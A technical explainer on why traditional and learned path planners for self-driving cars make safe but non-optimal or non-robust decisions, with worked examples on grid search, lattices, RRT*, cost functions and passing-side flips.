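# Robustness of learned and traditional path planners in autonomous vehicles, and why both can make non-optimal decisions

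## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and what makes a choice non-optimal

A path planner decides where a self-driving car goes next. The path it chooses can be safe and legal but still non-optimal. For example, a car 2.1 metres wide might be leaving a junction for a lane 3.5 metres wide, with two traffic cones at the lane's edges. The cones are clear of the strip of road the car needs, and in the middle of the lane it would have about 0.7 metres to spare on each side. If the planner treats the lane as blocked and sends the car through the adjacent lane, the car avoids a collision but takes a worse path than the one available. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, found a case of this kind in simulator tests of Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

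A non-optimal decision is one that is safe and good enough to complete the trip, but clearly worse than another option the car had. Both planners that follow hand-written procedures and planners that learn from data make such decisions. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that traditional algorithms often produce discontinuous paths, while machine-learning planners can become trapped in local minima. This is hard to test as stated because "discontinuous", "local minimum" and "optimal" each have several meanings in this field.

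### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) collect raw data, and a localisation module finds the car's position on a detailed map. Perception then identifies the drivable road and the objects on it, with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory for the ego vehicle (the car being controlled), and the control module converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

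A path is a curve on the road, and a trajectory is a path with timing added, so it also sets how fast the car moves along the curve. Car sensors deliver new data roughly every 100 milliseconds, so Alipour Sormoli, Koufos and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Hybrid Motion Planning Methods for Automated Driving Systems* that a planner should produce a new plan at least ten times a second.

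Errors in one stage carry into later stages, a weakness that Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Survey of Autonomous Driving*. If perception places a cone half a metre too far into the lane, a planner that avoids the lane is working correctly. Researchers who want to test the planner alone therefore often give it perfect perception data from a simulator, as Cheng and colleagues did.

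Planning usually has three layers, as described in *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022). Route planning picks the roads from start to destination. Behavioural planning makes the driving decisions along the way, such as whether to stop, keep going or change lane. Local planning turns each decision into a concrete trajectory. Alipour Sormoli and colleagues warn that the behavioural layer may pick a manoeuvre without checking that a workable trajectory exists for it. The reverse problem matters more in the scene with the cones, where the behavioural layer may rule out a lane that does have a workable trajectory. The local planner then can't use that lane, even if it is the better choice.

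End-to-end systems merge these steps. In the narrow sense, one neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that most current systems still compute objects, lanes and maps of free space along the way, and count as end-to-end because training tunes all of those parts towards the final driving behaviour. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls designs "modular end-to-end" if they keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts under one shared training objective.

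Companies disagree about how much of the driving to leave to a single learned network. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with one network in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* attributes the change to the difficulty of writing human values as code. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that checks them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks.

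### Families of planner

Graph-based planners represent the road as a fixed set of options and search for the lowest-cost sequence. In the simplest version, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, the options are the cells of a grid. A search method called A* uses an estimate of the remaining cost to choose which cell to examine next. Lattice planners replace the cells with short, predefined motions that a car can perform. A finer grid or lattice gives better paths, but computing time rises steeply.

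Sampling-based planners draw possible positions or motions, usually at random, instead of using the fixed layout, and keep the ones that avoid collisions. The rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT, grows a tree from the car's position by drawing one random sample at a time and joining it to the tree if the link is clear. The distinction between sampling and graph search is loose, and Alipour Sormoli and colleagues class lattices as a form of sampling with a predetermined pattern.

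An optimisation-based planner starts with a rough trajectory and adjusts it numerically to reduce a quantity such as length, travel time or energy use. Because it can shift the trajectory by any amount, its results tend to be smooth. However, it requires heavy computation, and its results depend on the starting trajectory, as a later paragraph explains.

Rule-based planners make decisions using hand-written conditions and scores. A very simple one follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes acceleration from a desired speed and a desired time gap to the car in front. In 2022, Wan and colleagues reported that behavioural planning in industry-grade systems generally ran on similar but far more elaborate programmed logic.

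Learned planners use a neural network to produce their output. Imitation learning adjusts the network until it reproduces what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning lets the network act, usually in simulation, and adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Such a network may output a manoeuvre, a trajectory, or direct steering and acceleration commands (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*). Developers often use imitation learning first, then reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous situations.

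Real systems combine these families. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that first places rows of points on the road ahead and connects them with smooth curves. A search method called dynamic programming then finds the chain of curves with the lowest total penalty, which determines roughly where the car will go and on which side it will pass each obstacle. Next, a numerical optimiser smooths the path within the corridor found by the search. The planner repeats this for every candidate lane and chooses among the results using penalties and safety rules. It treats traffic law as a hard constraint throughout.

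Planners that combine learned and traditional methods use learning at different points. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe networks that guide the sampling, optimisers that correct a network's plan, and networks that score candidates from a classical planner. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) sorts the field by the role that learning plays in the planner. A bad decision by a combined system may therefore come from any of its parts, and labelling the system "learned" or "traditional" does not identify which one.

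### Cost, and three separate questions

Most of these planners need a way to compare paths. A cost function supplies it: a number that the planner tries to make small, built from such things as delay, discomfort and closeness to obstacles. Fan and colleagues give a worked example for the path search in Apollo:

$$C_{total} = C_{smooth} + C_{obs} + C_{guidance}$$

The function *f(s)* gives the car's sideways offset at distance *s* along the lane. The smoothness term adds up the squares of the first three derivatives of *f*, each with its own weight, which penalises heading away from the lane's direction, curving tightly and changing curvature abruptly. The guidance term adds up the squared distance between *f(s)* and an ideal line, usually the lane's centre. The obstacle term depends on the gap between the car and each object. It is zero beyond an outer distance, grows as the gap shrinks,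 and jumps to a very large value once the gap falls below an inner safety distance.

The last of these shows how much one setting can affect the car's choice. If the inner distance is 0.5 metres, a car with 0.7 metres to spare beside each cone incurs a modest penalty and drives through. If the inner distance is 0.8 metres, the same gap counts as a collision.

It also shows that a path is optimal only relative to some reference. A planner can find the exact minimum of its cost function and still choose a path that any passenger would call silly, because the function has the wrong weights. Karnchanachari and colleagues observe that a cost function that captures human-like driving is difficult to write and in practice takes a lot of hand-tuning. Human driving is also an imperfect reference, because a recorded trajectory is, as Guan and colleagues put it, one driver's response to one history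 of interactions, and other responses may have been as good. Calling a decision non-optimal is therefore a judgement from outside the planner, and we can be most confident in it when the better path is obvious, as it is between the cones.

Safety, optimality and robustness are often confused. A plan is safe if the car avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and optimal if it is the best available in time, comfort and similar respects. Robustness here means that the plan stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A planner can have one of these properties without another. For example, a planner that always takes the slower lane, with or without cones, is robust but non-optimal. If a planner takes the faster lane until someone sets down a harmless cone, its original choice was optimal, but it is not robust. Safety is not entirely independent of the other two, since a needless lane change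 brings the car close to traffic it could have avoided.

Cheng and colleagues define robustness as a testable condition. The test starts with a scene in which the car takes the best path, and allows only changes that leave that path the best one. The car should take essentially the same path in every scene these changes can produce. If it doesn't, it has both failed the robustness test and made a non-optimal decision. The test must exclude changes that make another path better, because a planner that ignored a cone in the middle of the lane would be dangerous. Equally good paths are also a problem for this definition, because switching between them makes the decision no worse.

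### Three kinds of discontinuity, and getting stuck

"Discontinuous" can describe a kink within a single path. A route through grid cells may run straight and then turn 45 degrees at a point. The direction changes abruptly there even though the line is unbroken, so a moving car cannot follow it exactly. Smoothing can remove the kink without changing where the path leads.

The word can also describe a jump between successive plans. A planner might choose a path to the left of a parked van, then a tenth of a second later choose one to the right. Even if each plan is smooth, switching between them can make the car waver and leave other drivers unsure where it will go. Alipour Sormoli and colleagues list oscillation from cycle to cycle as a weakness of optimisation-based planners, and Fan and colleagues argue that a planner should consider this kind of stability when it compares lanes.

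The third meaning concerns a jump in the chosen path as the scene varies. If the van moves gradually across the road, the best path at first passes on the left and shifts a little with each movement, but at some position it switches to the right. Tang and Hauser (2018), in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*, explain that at such a point the trajectory changes completely even though the planner's problem and the cost of the solution have hardly changed. In this article, a decision flip is a switch of manoeuvre or passing side after a small change in the scene. Sometimes a flip is correct because the best path itself has moved, but it counts against the planner when the path it abandoned was still clearly better.

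A local minimum is a solution that no small change can improve, even though a better solution exists further away. A walker in thick fog who wants to reach the lowest ground and only ever steps downhill will stop in the first hollow, even if a much deeper valley lies over the next ridge. For an optimisation-based planner, the van acts as that ridge. If the planner starts with a trajectory that passes on the right, it can keep refining that trajectory, but it can't shift it gradually to the left because the trajectories in between would hit the van.

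For a learned planner, "local minimum" usually means a minimum among possible networks, not among possible paths. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, and it may settle on values that give mediocre driving but that no small adjustment improves. This happens before the car encounters the van. Local minima and decision flips can therefore occur in both learned and traditional planners.

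### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can show what an algorithm will find under stated conditions, such as the lowest-cost path on a given grid. They hold for every case that meets those conditions, but they do not show whether the grid or the cost function suits a real road.

Training experiments vary the data, the reward or the method and compare the resulting driving. This is how researchers learn whether a network has settled on poor behaviour, because a better result from a different training run shows that better behaviour was possible.

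Tests that alter scenes most closely resemble the episode with the cones. Many are metamorphic tests, which change an input when the correct effect on the output is known. For example, if the tester adds an object that should not matter, the path should not change. The tester therefore does not need to compute the ideal path for every new scene. These tests find failures but do not measure how often they would occur in ordinary traffic.

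Benchmarks test many planners on the same scenes, and what their results mean depends on how they score a plan. Open-loop evaluation compares the plan with what a human driver did. The plan never moves the car, so its mistakes have no consequences. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan drives a simulated car, and each new plan starts from wherever the last one led. *NuPlan* (2021) has two closed-loop settings. In the non-reactive setting, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a following car can hit the planner's car if it brakes where the human did not. In the reactive setting, other road users respond to the planner's car. Simulated drivers have usually followed simple rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, but *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with learned drivers that behave more like people.

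Closed-loop scores depend on how good driving is defined. In the version that Karnchanachari and colleagues describe, a scene's score can be cut, in the worst case to zero, if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision, leaves the drivable area, fails to make progress or drives against the traffic. The rest of the score is a weighted average, in which keeping clear of imminent collisions and making progress along the route each have a weight of 5, respecting the speed limit has a weight of 4 and comfort has a weight of 2. A smooth, lawful detour around two harmless cones might lose almost no points under this scoring.

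Records of cars on public roads, including recall filings, are the best evidence that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory, because they involve real sensors and real traffic. Tracing a failure to the planner is harder, since public records seldom include what the car perceived or which other paths it considered.

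## What is proved about graph search and random sampling, and where kinked paths come from

Cheng and colleagues blamed the non-optimal decisions of traditional planners on algorithms that often produce discontinuous paths. For graph search and random sampling, mathematical proofs partly settle whether this is right, because they establish which path each algorithm returns and under what conditions. The proofs also help explain the kinks, which have ordinary causes, such as a grid that allows only eight directions of travel.

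### A* on a grid

A* searches a graph, which is a set of points joined by weighted links. On a grid, the points are the cells that the car can occupy without hitting anything, and each cell is linked to its eight neighbours. A link's weight is usually its length, which is 1 cell width for a straight step and √2 (about 1.41) cell widths for a diagonal step.

For every cell it reaches, A* stores *g*, the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start. It adds *h* to this, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, often the straight-line distance. The search repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest *g + h* from a queue and calculates the cost of reaching each neighbour through that cell. If that route is the cheapest found so far to the neighbour, the search stores its cost and a link back to the cell. When the goal reaches the front of the queue, the search stops and follows the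 links back to the start.

The search returns the lowest-cost path in the graph if *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose the goal reaches the front of the queue with a total cost of 10. Every cell still in the queue has a *g + h* of at least 10, and any other route to the goal would have to pass through one of those cells, so it can't cost less than 10.

This proof covers only the paths that the graph contains. On open ground, the best real path is a straight line, and an eight-direction grid contains that line only if it runs along an axis or a diagonal. Take a goal at distance 1, at an angle *θ* of between 0 and 45 degrees from the nearest axis. The grid path must cover cos *θ* along the axis and sin *θ* across it. The diagonal steps provide all of the sideways movement and have a total length of √2 sin *θ*. The straight steps cover the remaining cos *θ* − sin *θ*. Together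 they come to

$$\cos\theta + (\sqrt{2}-1)\sin\theta = \frac{\cos(\theta - 22.5^\circ)}{\cos 22.5^\circ}$$

because √2 − 1 is the tangent of 22.5 degrees. The sum is largest at *θ* = 22.5 degrees, where it equals 1/cos 22.5°, or about 1.082. The cheapest grid path can therefore be up to 8.2% longer than the straight line.

The formula for the worst-case excess path length does not depend on cell size, so smaller cells do not reduce it. Adding more directions of movement does reduce it, to about 2.7% if the grid also allows steps of two cells forward and one across.

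When the goal is nine cells ahead and four across, every shortest path on the grid has five straight steps and four diagonal ones, which can be arranged in 126 orders. One of these paths turns once, by 45 degrees, and another turns eight times. They all have the same length, so if the planner minimizes only length, the number of kinks depends on how the program breaks ties.

The computation required also limits how fine a grid can be. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, note that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A stretch of road 100 metres long and 20 metres wide has 8,000 square cells with half-metre sides. Adding 16 possible headings makes 128,000 combinations, and adding ten possible speeds makes 1.28 million.

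### Lattices, hybrid A* and missed gaps

A state lattice uses drivable motions instead of grid links, and each of its points specifies a position, a heading and sometimes a curvature. *High-Dimensional Lattice Planning with Optimal Motion Primitives* (Botros and Smith, 2021) describes the construction. Before the trip, a program computes the best motions from a few reference points to the other lattice points, ignoring obstacles, and keeps a selection of them. On the road, the planner applies copies of these motions wherever they fit, discards those that would hit something, and searches the rest with A* or a similar method.

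A larger selection of motions gives better paths but slows the search. Botros and Smith measure this trade-off with *t*, the worst ratio of the cost of a path built from the selection to the cost of the best direct motion. If *t* is 1.1, the path to any lattice point has a cost at most 10% above that of the best direct motion. They calculate *t* without obstacles, so if a parked van blocks the lowest-cost combination of motions, the cost of the next best may exceed the 10% limit by a lot.

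Hybrid A* keeps the grid but lets the car be anywhere within a cell. From the car's exact position and heading, the search tries several steering angles over a short distance and records where each one ends. If two attempts end in the same cell, it keeps only the one with the better score. The paths are drivable, but the optimality proof for A* no longer holds, because the discarded attempt may have led towards a gap that the other cannot reach. The running time also varies with the scene. *Nonholonomic Motion Planning as Efficient as Piano Mover's* (Nistér, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2023) reports 9 milliseconds in a favourable parking scene and 150 in a less favourable one, which is already more than the 100 milliseconds available for a new plan.

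Several of these planners guarantee resolution completeness, which Karaman and Frazzoli define as the ability to return a valid path, if one exists, provided that the resolution is fine enough. The scene with the two cones shows why the resolution matters. With 0.7 metres to spare on each side, the car's centre can be anywhere in a strip 1.4 metres wide. Suppose that a planner uses cells 1 metre wide and accepts a cell only if all of it lies inside the strip. The strip contains a whole cell for only 40% of possible grid positions. For the other 60%, the planner treats an open lane as blocked, and moving both cones sideways by a few tens of centimetres can change whether it finds a path. If cells are 0.7 metres wide or less, at least one always fits inside the strip.

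A fixed lattice may have no finer resolution to switch to. Patel, Wilson and colleagues (2025) state in *aUToPath* that lattice planners are not resolution complete. Their lattice consists of lanes and lane changes laid out in advance from a map, so a barrel near the centre of a lane can block every stored motion even if the car could pass half a metre to one side.

Patel and colleagues, a University of Toronto team that builds a car for a student competition, tested this in simulation and on the road. The simulated car had to reach a point about 180 metres away. The lattice planner found a path in 21 milliseconds when there were four obstacles 7 metres apart, but found none when there were two obstacles 2 metres apart, which left a passage only slightly wider than the car. The team's own planner searches the lattice first, then draws random positions around where obstacles blocked the search.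 It found a path through the narrow passage in 2.7 seconds.

The road test used a Chevrolet Bolt and four barrels placed 6 metres apart in alternating lanes. The combined planner completed all eight trials. The lattice planner failed repeatedly between the first and second barrels even though the car had detected all four, so the fault was in planning rather than perception. The course was deliberately dense, and similar situations would be rare in ordinary traffic.

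Even when the lattice doesn't miss a gap, its path is usually not the best one. Bergman, Ljungqvist and Axehill (2019), in *Improved Path Planning by Tightly Combining Lattice-based Path Planning and Numerical Optimal Control*, give two reasons. First, the lattice offers only some positions and headings. Second, even with well-placed points, the stored motions are optimal on empty ground, but a path close to an obstacle often has to bend to fit it. They prove that if an obstacle forces the best path to bend in this way, motions computed without obstacles generally cannot reproduce it.

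Designers can't simply refine the lattice until these losses disappear. Nistér and colleagues at NVIDIA note that a finer lattice needs more and longer links per point, and that the planner cannot change course partway along a link. Their alternative uses only single-cell steps and runs on a graphics processor, where it can search a grid of 512 × 512 × 512 positions and headings many times a second. They designed it for parking and similar problems, where those three dimensions are enough, but driving among moving cars adds speed and time as further dimensions.

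### Why joined manoeuvres jerk the car

Lattice paths have no corners, but their curvature can jump where two stored motions join. Curvature measures how tightly a path bends, and equals 1 divided by the radius of the turn. It jumps, for example, when one motion ends straight and the next begins as an arc, even though the car's direction is continuous there. Botros and Smith describe such jumps as a known source of slip and discomfort.

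The effect on a passenger is easy to calculate. Sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the radius of the turn. On a straight it is zero. On an arc with a radius of 20 metres, at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{R} = \frac{10^2}{20} = 5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

At the join, the plan requires sideways acceleration to jump instantly from 0 to 5 m/s². That is about half the acceleration of gravity, and Patel and colleagues set their comfort limit at 3 m/s². Slowing to 7.7 m/s would bring the arc just within that limit, but the acceleration would still jump at the join.

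A real car can't follow the plan exactly, because its front wheels take time to turn. Suppose they turn at a steady rate and reach the right angle after half a second, when the car has travelled 5 metres. Over that distance the planned arc moves 0.63 metres sideways but the car moves only 0.21, so the car ends up about 0.4 metres outside its path. It also points about 7 degrees too far outwards. Between the two cones, the sideways error would use up more than half the spare room on one side.

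Planners avoid the jump by including curvature, or the steering angle, in each lattice point, so that motions join only where these values match. This adds a dimension to the search. Bergman and colleagues avoid the extra dimension by requiring the front wheels to point straight ahead at every lattice point. The joins are then smooth, but on a long bend made of several motions, the car, unlike a human driver, has to straighten its wheels between them.

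Lattice paths can also weave from side to side unnecessarily. Botros and Smith attribute this to the limited choice of motions. In their example, a simple diagonal movement is missing because the program computed all motions from a single starting heading. They add more starting headings, then remove redundant points from the finished path. The removal step finds the optimal set of points to skip, in time that grows with the square of the number of motions.

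### How RRT and RRT* build a path

RRT starts its tree with one point, the car's current position, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random point from the free space.
2. Find the point in the tree that is nearest to it.
3. Move from that nearest point towards the random one, by no more than a set distance.
4. If the straight link is free of collisions, add the new point and the link to the tree.

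Once a branch reaches the goal, the planner follows it back to the start to get the path. MIT's car used an RRT planner in a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles.

RRT* finds each new point in the same way, but then considers every tree point within a certain radius and attaches the new point to the one that gives the shortest route from the start. If any of these neighbours would have a shorter route through the new point, RRT* replaces that neighbour's old link with one from the new point. Suppose a neighbour lies 30 metres from the start along the tree, and the new point lies 24 metres from the start and 3 metres from the neighbour. The route through the new point is 27 metres, so RRT* makes the switch and saves 3 metres.

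Sampling-based planners that join points with straight links produce continuous paths with kinks where the links of the tree meet. Li (2022), in *Control of Automated Driving in Motion Planning*, repeats the common verdict that these trajectories are "not continuous and therefore jerky", which is wrong if taken literally. More samples do not necessarily remove the kinks. For a single point that can move in any direction, the shortest route around a rectangular obstacle consists of straight lines that bend at the obstacle's corners, and RRT* converges towards that route. A version that joins points with drivable curves avoids the kinks, but each link takes more computation.

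### What the theorems guarantee

In 2011, Karaman and Frazzoli proved two results that are still central to this field. The first is that, with probability 1, RRT does not converge to the best path, however long it runs. Its best path can only improve as the tree grows, but it levels off at a result worse than the optimum. An intuitive reason is that RRT always links a new point to the nearest existing one, even if linking to another would give a better route, and never changes a link afterward. The final result varies from run to run, which is why some engineers ran RRT several times and kept the best path. The theorem does not establish how far the result is from the optimum, and in an easy scene the gap may be small.

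The second result is that RRT* almost surely does converge to the best path, provided that its search radius shrinks slowly enough. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the radius they specify is

$$r(n) = \gamma\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

where *γ* is a constant that must exceed a threshold set by the amount of free space. This keeps the work manageable, because the average number of neighbours to check grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

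Both results rest on assumptions that don't fully hold on roads. The samples must be independent and spread over the whole free space. The best path must have some clearance or be the limit of paths that do. The vehicle must be able to move in any direction, because Karaman and Frazzoli left limits on vehicle motion to separate work. Other researchers have since extended RRT* to cars and similar vehicles.

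Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*, found a gap in the 2011 proof for RRT*. That proof places a chain of small balls along a near-optimal path and shows that each neighbouring pair contains samples drawn in the right order. This does not ensure that a single sequence of samples runs through all the balls in the right order, so some links may point backwards. Their corrected proof uses a larger radius, with the exponent 1/(*d* + 1) in place of 1/*d*. For 10,000 points in two dimensions, ignoring constants, the radius is about three times as large. With this radius, they prove that, for any margin chosen in advance, the probability that RRT* finds a path within that margin of the best one approaches 1 as samples are added. They did not show that RRT* fails with the smaller radius, only that the 2011 proof had not established that it works.

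Both results describe what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, so they don't bound the error after a tenth of a second, by which time a car needs an answer. Karaman and Frazzoli also prove that, outside trivial cases, the probability of having found the exact best path after any finite number of samples is zero. There is a bound on the probability of finding no path at all, and it falls exponentially with the number of samples. However, the rate depends on the shape of the free space and can be very slow in a tight scene. The survey *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020) still listed convergence rates as a subject for further work.

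Patel and colleagues also ran AIT*, a more recent sampling-based planner with the same kind of guarantee as RRT*, on their two simulated scenes. It was the slowest planner in both, taking more than 10 seconds each time. Despite its stronger guarantee, its path in the wider scene was longer than the lattice's, at 190.2 metres against 188.9. In the narrow scene it found a path of 183.9 metres, nearly 5 metres shorter than the combined planner's.

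### The same scene, two different paths

Random sampling has a further consequence for robustness, which a narrow gap makes easy to see. Suppose the planner draws positions and headings over a stretch of road with an area of 420 square metres. To get between the cones, it needs a sample in a patch of 4.2 square metres, which is 1% of the area, with a heading within 18 degrees of the lane's direction, which is 10% of all headings. The useful region is then 0.1% of the space. The chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss it is

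$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In 37% of runs, the planner misses the gap between the cones and takes whatever detour it has. If it plans twice for the same scene, there is about a 47% chance (2 × 0.37 × 0.63) that one run finds the gap and the other misses it. Lowering the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 4,600 samples, and a region one tenth the size would need ten times as many. *Hierarchical Sampling-based Planner with LTL Constraints and Text Prompting* (Ge, Zhang and Huang, 2025) also describes narrow passages as a notable weakness of random sampling.

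Engineers can make the planner repeatable by using the same sequence of random numbers each time, so that identical scenes give identical paths. But a small change in the scene, such as a cone moved by a few centimetres, can block a link that the tree used before and change everything that grew from that link. A planner that passes a test with an exactly repeated scene may therefore still fail when the scene is altered slightly.

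Drawing more samples in promising places is a better remedy, and Patel and colleagues chose it. Their planner concentrates samples around blocked lattice points but still draws some from the whole free space, so the convergence guarantee still applies. In the narrow scene it succeeded several times faster than AIT*, but it still took 2.7 seconds, which is a long time for a moving car.

### What smoothing and refinement repair

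Few planners send a raw path from a grid or tree directly to the steering. The simplest way to smooth the path is to fit a curve through its points, which removes the corners but can cut into an obstacle that the original path avoided. A more thorough method uses the path as the starting point for numerical optimisation, which also keeps the result drivable and clear of obstacles.

Bergman and colleagues measured how much such a step improves a path, and how much the improvement depends on the starting path. They gave the optimiser three kinds of starting path. The first consisted of straight lines and ignored how a vehicle moves. The second respected the turning circle but let the steering angle jump. The third came from a lattice that used the full vehicle model and the same cost function as the optimiser.

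| Test | Success from straight lines | Success when steering can jump | Success from full model | Mean cost before and after, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel parking, car | 62% | 90.7% | 100% | 35.7 → 27.5 |
| Several routes past obstacles, car | 54.5% | 75.3% | 100% | 59.9 → 50.2 |
| Loading site, truck and trailer | 43.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 184 → 164 |

The last column shows that the cost of a lattice path could be reduced by 11% to 23% on average. A kinked starting path can also make the optimiser fail, as it did in about half of the cases when it started from straight lines. All of these tests were slow manoeuvres in tight spaces, and even the quickest combination that always succeeded took 0.9 seconds on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about motorway driving.

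Smoothing the path afterwards does not change which side of an obstacle the car passes. Bergman and colleagues designed their method so that the search makes discrete choices, such as the passing side, and the optimiser improves the path with those choices fixed. Nistér and colleagues note that trajectory optimisation is necessarily local. If the search picks the worse side, the result is therefore a smooth, comfortable path on that side.

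Other recent planners divide the work in the same way. *An Efficient Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in Unstructured Environments* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses hybrid A* to find a first path, then optimises its shape and timing together. The search also determines which stretches the car drives forwards and which in reverse, and the optimiser can't change that. In the Toronto car of 2025, the planner labels each corner of a barrel as left or right of the path the search found, and the optimiser must keep to those labels. The optimiser can run several times to improve the path. In 25 simulated scenes, more repetitions generally left more room between the car and the barrels, but never moved the car to the other side of a barrel.

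Apollo's planner shows the reason for this split clearly. Its second step uses quadratic programming, which finds the best solution quickly and reliably, but only for convex problems. In a convex problem, any point midway between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. An obstacle in the middle of the road makes the problem non-convex, because a path halfway between one on the left and one on the right would go through the obstacle. The coarse search therefore has to come first. Li explains that the planner builds a convex space around its decision to edge past an obstacle, yield to it or overtake. Fan and colleagues apply the same two steps to the path and then to the speed, and alternate between them. They reported in 2018 that dozens of Baidu's vehicles had used the system since September 2017.

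The coarse search is also the step most likely to run late. Li found that it took so much computation that the planner sometimes missed its deadline, and proposed placing more of the candidate points near the previous trajectory and fewer elsewhere. In simulation, this cut the computing time by about two thirds. It should also make successive plans more alike, but the planner may be slower to find a better route far from the one it is already following.

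Because of the split, smoothing cannot correct a poor choice of which side to pass an obstacle on. The search compares the two sides by their costs before refinement, and refinement may lower one much more than the other. Suppose the coarse path on the left costs 100 and the one on the right 105. If refinement would save 11% on the left and 23% on the right, which are the lowest and highest average savings that Bergman and colleagues measured, the final costs would be 89 and 81. The right side would be better, but the planner has already chosen the left and never refines the right. Refining both sides would solve this but take roughly twice the computation, which doubles again with each further obstacle that the car could pass on either side.

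Apollo makes this fuller comparison only between candidate lanes. It relies on the coarse search to choose which side of an obstacle within a lane to pass on.

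## Why a small change can move the best path, and why some planners get stuck

Smoothing cannot undo a bad choice of passing side, so how a planner makes that choice matters a lot. Even when the planner knows the exact cost of each side, moving an obstacle by two centimetres may change which side is better. A single obstacle on an empty road is enough to show this. The same example explains how numerical optimisers get stuck, and why some neural networks steer straight at an obstacle that every human driver avoided.

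### One obstacle and two sides

Suppose a car is following a straight line and an obstacle stands *y* metres to the left of it. A negative *y* means that the obstacle is to the right. The car's centre must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle's centre, so the car has to move 2 + *y* metres sideways to pass on the left, or 2 − *y* metres to pass on the right. Let the cost be the square of that distance:

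$$C_{left} = (2+y)^2 \qquad C_{right} = (2-y)^2$$

These formulas apply while *y* is between −2 and 2. Beyond that range, the car can drive straight on.

When *y* is −0.01, passing on the left costs 3.96 and passing on the right costs 4.04, so the best path runs 1.99 metres to the left of the line. When *y* is +0.01, the two costs swap, and the best path runs 1.99 metres to the right. Moving the obstacle 2 centimetres moves the best path almost 4 metres, but the lowest cost stays at 3.96.

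A planner that always finds the lowest-cost path must therefore flip as the obstacle crosses the line. The flip is harmless in cost, because the two sides differ by only

$$C_{left} - C_{right} = 8y$$

When the obstacle is one centimetre past the tie, the wrong side costs 0.08 more, or about 2%. This difference grows steadily as the obstacle moves away from the tie. At *y* = 0.5, the left side costs 6.25 and the right side costs 2.25.

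A path can be bent gradually into any other path on the same side of the obstacle, but not into one on the other side without crossing the obstacle. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Vehicle Path Planning Using Quadratic Optimization for Baidu Apollo Open Platform*, call these sets of paths homotopy groups and describe choosing between them as a non-trivial decision. Ten obstacles that the car could pass on either side give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although not all of them are drivable.

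### When a flip is harmless

A general result, the maximum theorem that the French mathematician Claude Berge published in 1959, covers far more than this example. It has three conditions:

- The cost varies continuously with both the path and the scene.
- Every scene has at least one allowed path, and the set of allowed paths is compact, which for a path described by a finite list of numbers means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges.
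- The set of allowed paths varies continuously with the scene, so that no option appears or vanishes abruptly.

Under these conditions, the best cost varies continuously with the scene. The best path does too, except where two or more paths tie for best and it may jump.

The theorem gives a way to tell a proper switch from a faulty one. If one side is clearly better and a tiny change in the scene makes the planner switch to the other, then either the planner is not finding the best path or one of the theorem's conditions has failed. In the worked example, a side that is better by 4 stays better until the obstacle has moved half a metre, so a switch after 1 centimetre would mean the planner had failed to find the best path.

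The third condition can easily fail on a real road. Suppose the car can move at most 1.5 metres to the right before it reaches the kerb, so it can pass on the right only if *y* is at least 0.5. Just below that value, the car has to go left at a cost of almost 6.25. At 0.5, it can pass on the right at a cost of 2.25. A 1-centimetre change in *y* can therefore change the best cost by about 4, so the flip matters a great deal even though the planner chooses the best available path in both cases.

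A planner's design can also cause such jumps. For example, a hard safety distance or a coarse grid can make the planner treat the gap between the two cones as blocked. The planner then finds the best of the paths it allows, but the set of allowed paths has changed for a reason that has little to do with the road.

### Whether any rule can avoid the jump

A planner can avoid flipping by giving up optimality. If it always passes on the left, its path is 2 + *y* metres from the line, which changes smoothly as the obstacle moves. But this planner would swerve 5 metres to the left for an obstacle 3 metres to the left, even though the road straight ahead is clear.

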